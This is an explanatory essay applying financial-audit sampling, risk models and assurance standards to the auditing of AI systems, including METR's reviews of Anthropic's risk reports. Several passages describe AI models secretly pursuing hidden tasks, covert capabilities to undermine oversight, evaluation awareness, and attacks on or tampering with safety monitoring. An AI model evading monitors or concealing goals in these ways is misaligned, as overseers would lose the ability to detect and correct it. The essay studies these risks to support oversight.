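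| | Comparisons miss 10% | Comparisons miss 30% | Comparisons miss 50% | No credit for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls miss 10% | None | None | None | 14 |
| Controls miss 30% | None | 12 | 22 | 35 |
| Controls miss 50% | None | 22 | 32 | 45 |
| No credit for controls | 14 | 35 | 45 | 59 |

### Where the percentages come from

Of the four risks, the auditor can control only the sample's risk by calculation. The others are judgements, and the sample size depends heavily on them. An auditor who puts inherent risk at 50 per cent instead of 100 needs only 8 selections. If the controls actually miss 80 per cent of errors and the comparisons miss half, the 22 selections leave an audit risk of 13 per cent. In the cells marked "None", two optimistic judgements are enough to eliminate the sample.

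Auditors support their judgement of control risk by testing the controls, often with a sample like the sixty invoices. But that test measures how often staff followed a rule, not how many errors the rule catches. A manager who signs every invoice without reading it has a failure rate of zero and misses every wrong amount. A clean sample of sixty can't justify the 50 per cent figure unless the auditor also has reason to think that approval catches errors.

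Some controls work only in combination. Suppose a company needs both an approval and a matching delivery record to stop a false invoice. If 3 per cent of invoices lack the approval and a different 3 per cent lack the record, each control is within a 5 per cent limit on failures, but the combination fails for 6 per cent. The PCAOB therefore has auditors treat such a combination as a single procedure.

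The sample can also show that an earlier judgement was wrong. If customers report many errors in their balances, the auditor may need to reconsider how much to rely on the controls over sales. If the auditor no longer relies on them at all, the sample rises from 22 items to 35, before any allowance for the errors already found.

An auditor may use the same invoices to test both a control and the amounts. The PCAOB permits this if the sample is large enough for whichever test needs the larger one. Sharing a sample saves work, but if it happens to leave out the bad invoices, both the control and the amounts will look better than they are.

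### When the layers fail together

PCAOB's appendix calls the risks "independent", though they often aren't. Multiplying related risks still gives the right answer as long as each figure covers only the errors that got past the earlier layers, which is how the standard defines AP and TD. But an auditor rarely knows how well a comparison works on the particular errors that the controls missed, and may use its general success rate instead.

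Suppose the comparisons miss 30 per cent of all errors but 60 per cent of those that get past the controls, because the comparisons and the controls rely on the same sales report. With 22 selections, the audit risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.33, or 10 per cent, twice what the auditor planned. Increasing the sample to 35 brings the risk back to 5 per cent.

A larger sample helps much less when the cause that defeats the other checks also defeats the sample. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 errors are frauds by senior managers who can override the controls, adjust the figures that the auditors use for comparison, and forge documents for any sampled item, so that all 100 go undetected. Of the other 900 errors, the controls miss 400, the comparisons miss about 22 per cent of those 400, or 89, and the samples miss a third of the 89, or about 30. About 130 errors therefore survive, and the audit risk is 13 per cent.

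The controls still miss 500 of the 1,000 errors, and the comparisons alone would still miss 300. An auditor who multiplied those overall rates would calculate an audit risk of 5 per cent, as before. Increasing each sample from 22 to 59 would leave about 104 errors, and checking every item would leave 100.

It would be better to add a check the managers can't influence, such as letters sent directly to customers. If the letters exposed half the frauds, they would remove 50 errors, about twice as many as the larger samples would.

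The 5 per cent is also easy to misread, because the share of favourable opinions that are wrong depends on whether companies correct the errors that auditors find. In the original example, 50 errors survive among 1,000 accounts. If the companies correct every error found, all 1,000 accounts get a favourable opinion and 5 per cent of those opinions are wrong. If the companies refuse, only 550 get a favourable opinion, and 9 per cent of those are wrong. The model also ignores good accounts that the auditor rejects, which was Woodhead's objection.

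The PCAOB doesn't present the formula as a complete account of the risks. The formula assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, so it leaves out the forged documents in the example, which may be where an auditor most needs help.

### Layers of evidence about an AI system

Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of an isolated model are not enough to judge a company's safety claims, because the risk also depends on the software and hardware around the model and on how the company makes decisions. They want auditors to see the model's internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. These sources correspond roughly to the layers of a financial audit:

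| Layer in a financial audit | Counterpart for an AI system | Can anyone measure how much it misses? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Training records and the behaviour of earlier models | No, this is a judgement |
| Controls | Filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, on attacks that testers write |
| Controls | Monitoring of what the model does | Yes, in staged scenarios |
| Analytical procedures | Incident history | Only if the detection rate of the monitoring is known |
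| Analytical procedures | Inspection of the model's internals | Only for problems that researchers plant |
| Test of details | Sampled tests and conversations | Yes, apart from nonsampling risk |

Some of the best measurements are of monitoring. In an experiment described in a February progress report by METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, one model reviewed another's actions and flagged signs that it was pursuing a second task besides its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the model it watched. A detection rate may therefore stop being valid when the developer upgrades the monitored model but not the monitor.

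URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), reports a catch rate of more than 80 per cent in artificial scenarios. Real attempts may be harder to catch. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises in which people attacked a developer's internal monitoring, one on part of Anthropic's system and one on OpenAI's. Both exposed new vulnerabilities. A catch rate measured before such an exercise can't account for attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

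The rate may also describe only part of a system. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publishing it, to make clear that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring.

A simpler problem with filters is that they may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. If a filter catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 90 per cent of traffic, and dangerous requests are spread evenly, it misses 14.5 per cent of them, nearly three times the 5 per cent expected from its test results. A financial auditor would look for such gaps by testing whether the control operated throughout the year.

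The strength of a clean incident history as evidence depends on how reliably monitoring catches incidents. If monitoring catches each incident 80 per cent of the time, the chance that it would miss all of three incidents is less than 1 per cent. If it catches each incident only 10 per cent of the time, that chance is 73 per cent.

Inspecting a model's internals is harder to evaluate. Researchers can train a problem into a model and see whether an inspection finds it, but nobody has a complete list of the hidden problems that arose naturally. A worrying result can give an auditor reason to investigate, but an inspection that finds nothing doesn't justify putting a figure such as 30 per cent into the formula.

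### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides that into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

The hospital could write one for its assistant. The main claim might be that no more than 0.5 per cent of conversations contain a failure that staff don't catch in time. Three smaller claims could support it:

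- The assistant fails in no more than 2 per cent of conversations. The evidence is the clinicians' random sample.
- A second model flags at least 80 per cent of the failures. The evidence is a test with planted failures.
- Staff deal with every flagged conversation in time. The evidence is the hospital's own records.

If all three are true, staff miss at most 2 × 0.2, or 0.4 per cent. If the first two each have 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that both are true is at least 90 per cent.

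The sample supports only the first of these claims, and the argument can fail even if the sample is sound. Suppose half of the assistant's failures happen because it doesn't recognise an unusual description of an emergency, and the second model doesn't recognise these descriptions either. The second model catches none of those failures and 80 per cent of the others. It therefore misses 60 per cent overall, and the rate of uncaught failures rises to 1.2 per cent. The test with planted failures would not reveal this if the clinicians had planted only familiar descriptions.

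The hospital can avoid the multiplication by sampling the conversations that no safeguard flagged. If clinicians read a random sample of 598 and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in those conversations is 0.5 per cent, however closely related the two models' mistakes are. This takes more reading than testing the assistant alone, because failures are rarer among conversations that have passed the safeguards. Comparing the log with the hospital's emergency admissions would be a useful extra check, since those records don't depend on either model.

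Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this kind of argument to some of the most capable AI models. One part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model uses its access to important systems in harmful ways. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims, most of which use words such as "unlikely" or "low" rather than percentages. According to The Next Web, the company rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

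Four kinds of evidence support the claim that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely: tests of the model's behaviour, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of the actual training process. They are not fully independent, because several depend on another of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to undermine the company's oversight without getting caught.

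If that claim is false, the clean tests, the good record of earlier models and the lack of alarming incidents all become weaker evidence at once. Covert capabilities are a shared cause of failure, like the senior managers in the accounting example. Anthropic lists them as a possible limitation in its report, along with evaluation awareness and sudden changes in larger models. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which adds little independent evidence because the doubts are about Claude.

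### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (2026) weighed a weak sample against other evidence when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detailed answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. A financial auditor testing a control would ordinarily do the opposite and count a missing document as a failure. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

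METR agreed in the end because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own tests had shown that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence here because the model was publicly available, so many people could have tried.

Anthropic's February report also relied heavily on evidence that the public couldn't see. METR received some of it but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic had shown METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

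METR reviewed two parts of the August report separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers with this level of access can check whether an argument makes sense, but they must rely on the company for most of its facts.

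METR had much more access for the part on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

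An auditor who projected an error of $49,250 against a limit of $50,000 would not conclude that the account was safely within the limit. The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

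Most of the team concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The evidence was uneven. Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method mattered more than the random error. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give those polls very little weight, because a faster programmer may still have to wait for a model to finish training.

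Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the rise harder to explain as a single jump. A list of released models is an incomplete sampling frame for a company's progress, and in this case the missing models were the newest.

However, the benchmark scores, training data and interviews all came from Anthropic. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. If Anthropic's records were wrong or it had shown METR an unrepresentative selection, several kinds of evidence would have been misleading at once. There is no sign that this happened, but agreement between these kinds of evidence is less convincing than it would be if they came from separate sources.

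Readers outside the company may also be unable to see important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies earlier that year, METR had reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

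METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors can read them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and suggest that boards and sometimes regulators receive the full reports while the public gets a redacted version. Without such a body, outsiders can examine only the published benchmark evidence, which is compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling. They have to trust METR about the rest.

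## Choosing a level of assurance and wording the conclusion

Outsiders who can't see an auditor's evidence have to rely on the wording of the conclusion. Financial auditors therefore choose from a short list of standard conclusions, depending on how much evidence they obtained and what they found in it. The hospital's auditor could use the same list:

| Conclusion | When an auditor gives it | Example from the hospital |
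|---|---|---|
| Unmodified opinion | There is enough evidence, and it shows no material problem | Every group of conversations is within its limit |
| Qualified opinion, because of failures | There is a material problem in one part | Conversations in other languages exceed their limit |
| Qualified opinion, because of missing evidence | The auditor couldn't check one part that might matter | The pharmacy won't share its records, so nobody can tell whether reported orders took place |
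| Adverse opinion | There are material problems throughout | Three of the four groups exceed their limits |
| Disclaimer of opinion | So much evidence is missing that the auditor can't form an opinion | The hospital hands over only conversations that its own staff picked |

A qualified opinion is worded like an unmodified one with an exception, such as "except for conversations in languages other than English". If the exception is due to missing evidence, the auditor writes "except for the possible effects of" whatever they could not check.

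Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite the financial standards on modified opinions as precedent. But those standards are milder than that. An auditor who lacks evidence gives a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, which in this case means that the auditor doesn't know whether something is wrong. Auditors give an adverse opinion only when they have found something wrong.

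All five conclusions belong to a reasonable-assurance engagement. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor writes only that nothing came to their attention. If 2 per cent of the hospital's conversations fail, an auditor who reads 20 at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding no failures. The chance falls to 30 per cent with 60 conversations and to about 0.2 per cent with 300. An auditor who found nothing could write the same sentence after reading any of these samples.

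The level of assurance should depend on what the reader will do with the result. Limited assurance may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to extend a small trial that nurses already supervise, but a board about to open the assistant to every patient needs a higher level.

### Opinions on subjects other than accounts

ISAE 3000, which the IAASB issued in its current form in 2013, is the general international standard for assurance outside historical financial information. Practitioners have used it for sustainability reports and privacy controls, among other things, and nothing in it rules out using it for an AI system. The practitioner doesn't have to be an accountant, but must follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants.

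The standard requires three parties: someone responsible for the subject, someone who will use the report, and a practitioner independent of the person responsible. It also requires criteria for measuring the subject, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The assistant is safe" is not a reliable criterion, because two competent clinicians could apply it to the same conversation and disagree. The hospital's written definition of a failure is much more likely to pass.

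Readers must also be able to see the criteria. A developer could hire someone to check its models against a confidential internal standard, but the public would learn almost nothing from a report that the models "met the standard."

If an auditor sets out to give reasonable assurance but can't get enough evidence, ISAE 3000 also doesn't allow them to switch to limited assurance for that reason. Otherwise, auditors could present a failed audit as a successful review.

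### How dependable reasonable assurance has been

American inspectors regularly check whether financial auditors did enough work to support their opinions. The most serious type of finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. The deficiency rate therefore measures how often firms claimed more assurance than their work could support.

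*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, based on inspections of parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
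| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The rate for all firms was 46 per cent in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Size matters a good deal even among the largest firms. Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5 per cent in 2025, but BDO had 34 per cent and Grant Thornton 33 per cent, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), which lists all six firms. Inspectors found faults in an even higher share of the brokerage firm audits they selected, 66 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

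A deficiency in an audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from an American audit industry body, counts one restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025, apparently those of the six largest US firms. This is weaker evidence of good auditing than it looks, because if only one set of accounts in 100 is materially wrong before the audit, auditors who approved every set without doing any work would still be right 99 times in 100. The inspectors also work from the auditor's files and the company's public filings, without access to the company's books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are misstated.

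PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how an auditor can issue an unsupported opinion. Three of the 64 audits had a Part I.A deficiency. In one, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices that a company used to record some of its revenue, but sized its sample as if it could rely on controls, so the sample was too small. In the earlier example, the sample rose from 22 items to 35 when the auditor could not rely on controls.

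The 5 per cent rate can't be projected to all of Deloitte's audits. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 because they looked risky and 4 because they involved particular topics, and picked only 12 at random. All three deficient audits were among the 48. Finding no deficiencies in the 12 random audits gives an upper bound of 22 per cent on the deficiency rate, and that bound applies only to the parts of the audits that the inspectors read.

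### Better audits or gentler inspectors

The Big Four's figure fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that luck explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The post suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. Since the start of the second Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission has cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports' dates were spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The post acknowledges that any explanation is speculative.

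The figure of 1 in 14,000 holds only if the inspected audits were random samples, and the PCAOB warns that it looks at a different mix of audits each year, so the results are not necessarily comparable. The suspicion is still reasonable, because inspectors would have reported 8 per cent if the true rate had stayed at 20 per cent and they had caught only 40 per cent of the deficiencies. Outsiders can't use the published rates to tell these explanations apart. The PCAOB's chairman says the board is working to identify what produced the results.

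Elsewhere, inspection results have worsened since 2022. Regulators from 52 jurisdictions contribute to an annual survey of inspections at the six largest international audit networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35 per cent of inspected audits had at least one finding in 2025, compared with 26 per cent in 2022 and 47 per cent in 2014. A substantial minority of inspected audits still fall short, even though auditing has had a century of practice, legal liability and public inspectors.

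### The expectation gap

Since the 1970s accountants have used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises and what it does promise. Part of the gap comes from people who expect certainty, which no auditor can give, and part comes from reasonable demands that the standards don't include. The rest comes from auditors who don't follow the standards, and the inspection rates are evidence only about that last part.

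American companies' quarterly accounts normally get only a review, which is a form of limited assurance. The auditor gives a full opinion only once a year, and even that doesn't promise that every figure is true. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article in favour of AI auditing by the American advocacy group Transparency Coalition, overstates this assurance when it says financial audits assure markets that "The quarterlies filed by Apple and IBM are true."

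If people who campaign for audits can misread financial audits, they will probably misread AI audits too. Investors have some idea of what profit is, but "safe" could mean that a chatbot is polite, that it won't help anyone build a weapon, or that nobody can steal it.

### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues try to limit such misunderstandings by defining four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

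| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, sending prompts to several versions of one system, with a little non-public information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
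| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to the inside of key systems, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | The auditor repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas nobody sampled, secret training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | The auditor can see every major training run, and records of computing use rule out others above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
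| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead.

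An auditor at the second level assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Both assumptions matter. Suppose a company uses 40 versions of its models internally, one of which has no safety filters, and the auditor examines five. If the auditor picks the five at random, there is an 87.5 per cent chance of missing it, but nobody can calculate the chance if the company suggests which five to examine.

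Random selection would solve only part of the problem, because the company might leave the dangerous version off the list. The third level addresses this by accounting for the company's computing power. A hidden training run has to use chips, so it should leave a gap in the records.

The level names could create their own expectation gap. Reasonable assurance in finance covers material fraud as well as honest error. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their first two levels to find some errors but are much less hopeful about fraud. A reader who assumes "moderate" means roughly what accountants call "reasonable" would expect too much.

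In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, provided that trade secrets were better protected and methods were standardized. Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit, so the second condition was not met in time.

METR's autumn study of Anthropic had some features of an AAL-2 audit, such as staff interviews and internal data, but it covered only the speed of research. It seems that auditors can now do parts of an AAL-2 audit, and that the mid-2026 target for a full one was missed. The target dates are early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues called both dates uncertain and said they depended on significant investment.

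### The White House Accord and state laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

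The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, but under ISAE 3000 a practitioner should establish that the criteria are suitable before taking the job. Since the standards are internal, a company could make its audit easier by writing undemanding ones.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

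Three states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, which Transparency Coalition summarises. The group helped to shape some of them.

- Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication.
- California has told a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
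- Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

As Stan and Transparency Coalition describe them, none of these measures includes a tolerable failure rate or a materiality threshold. There may be no agreed basis for setting either yet. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the American digital-rights group CDT, finds little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

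An auditor can't work out a sample size without a threshold. One auditor might set the threshold at one harmful answer in 1,000 and another at one in a million. Both could report "no material failures", and a reader couldn't tell that one test was a thousand times as large as the other.

### Whether to call it an audit yet

Brundage and colleagues argue for starting audits now. Otherwise, companies will assess themselves while under pressure to release products quickly. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found safety problems that developers fixed before release. An auditor who works with several companies can compare them and pass on good practice, and a company that expects outside scrutiny has a reason to fix problems earlier. Financial auditors tested samples for decades before they had a good theory of how to do it.

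The objection is more to calling this work an "audit" than to the work itself. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. Desai warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. If a certified model then causes a disaster, people may stop trusting AI audits, including the good ones.

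Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. The people Krywko interviewed were doubtful. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, said auditors given a million documents and no access to people would get nothing done. But he also expected embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

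Financial auditors face a similar problem, since they spend weeks in their clients' offices and the clients pay them. They manage it with independence rules and outside inspection, which AI auditing mostly lacks.

The work should start now, but most of it should have a more modest name than "audit". That word could be kept for engagements with published criteria, a population the auditor has checked for completeness, and items the auditor chose. Three weeks of sending prompts to a model is a test, and readers are less likely to be misled if the report calls it that.

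### Three conclusions from the same results

Suppose the hospital's auditor carried out the plan for October and got these results:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Failures allowed | Failures found | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an emergency symptom | 300 | 300 | 3 | 2 | 0.7% (all read) |
| Not in English | 400 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| About a child | 800 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 3.2% |
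| Everything else | 8,500 | 313 | 2 | 1 | 1.5% |

The assistant also received the clinicians' 3,000 written emergency messages and failed to pass 14 of them to a nurse. All 14 described one of two kinds of stroke.

An overstated conclusion:

> Our independent audit found the assistant to be 99.7 per cent safe. Patients can rely on it for medical advice.

The percentage is a real estimate, made by projecting each group's failures and adding them up, which gives about 33 failures in 10,000 conversations. But the upper bounds together allow about 175, and the confidence that all three sampled groups are within their bounds is only guaranteed to be at least 85 per cent. The first sentence also presents a result from October's conversations as a permanent property of the assistant. Nobody tested the claim in the second sentence, and the stroke results count against it.

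A conclusion that is too vague:

> We tested the assistant using recognised methods and identified no significant concerns about its safety.

This might be true if "significant" means "above the agreed limits", but a reader can't know whether it does. An auditor could write the same sentence after checking 20 conversations or 20,000. It also leaves out the strokes, which a doctor would surely call significant.

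A justified conclusion:

> In our opinion, the assistant met the hospital's published criteria, in all material respects, in the conversations that patients began in October. The board set the failure limits before we began. Two clinicians read all 300 conversations that mentioned an emergency symptom and random samples totalling 499 of the others. They found four failures. At 95 per cent confidence for each group, the failure rate was at most 5.0 per cent in languages other than English, 3.2 per cent in conversations about children and 1.5 per cent in the remainder. In a separate test, the assistant failed to pass 14 of 3,000 written emergency messages to a nurse. All 14 concerned two kinds of stroke. The hospital should correct this before it relies on the assistant to recognise strokes. We do not know how often patients send such messages. This opinion does not cover later conversations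 or patients who gave up on the app. It no longer applies to the assistant in use if the supplier updates the model, or if the hospital changes the assistant's instructions or the records it can search.

The third version is longer and would not work well as an advertisement, but it shows the board that the limit for patients writing in other languages was loose and that the assistant barely met it. A second failure among those 93 conversations would have led to a qualified opinion. The stroke finding is in the main text because some readers will need it more than the failure rates.

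### Questions to ask about an audit report

- Which version of the system does the conclusion cover, in what setting and between which dates?
- What counts as a failure, how many are acceptable, and who decided this before seeing the results?
- Who chose the items, and from what list? How did the auditor check that the list was complete?
- How many separate items did the auditor check, not counting rewordings, how many failed, and what is the upper bound?
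- How often does the person or model marking the answers miss a failure?
- Could the system have recognised the test, or could the company have prepared for it?
- Which important groups have their own results, and which disappear into the average?
- What did the auditor ask for and not get, and does the opinion change as a result?
- Who paid the auditor, who could edit or redact the report, and did the same firm help to design the controls?
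- What change or date would end the conclusion's validity?
- Does the press release claim more than the signed opinion?
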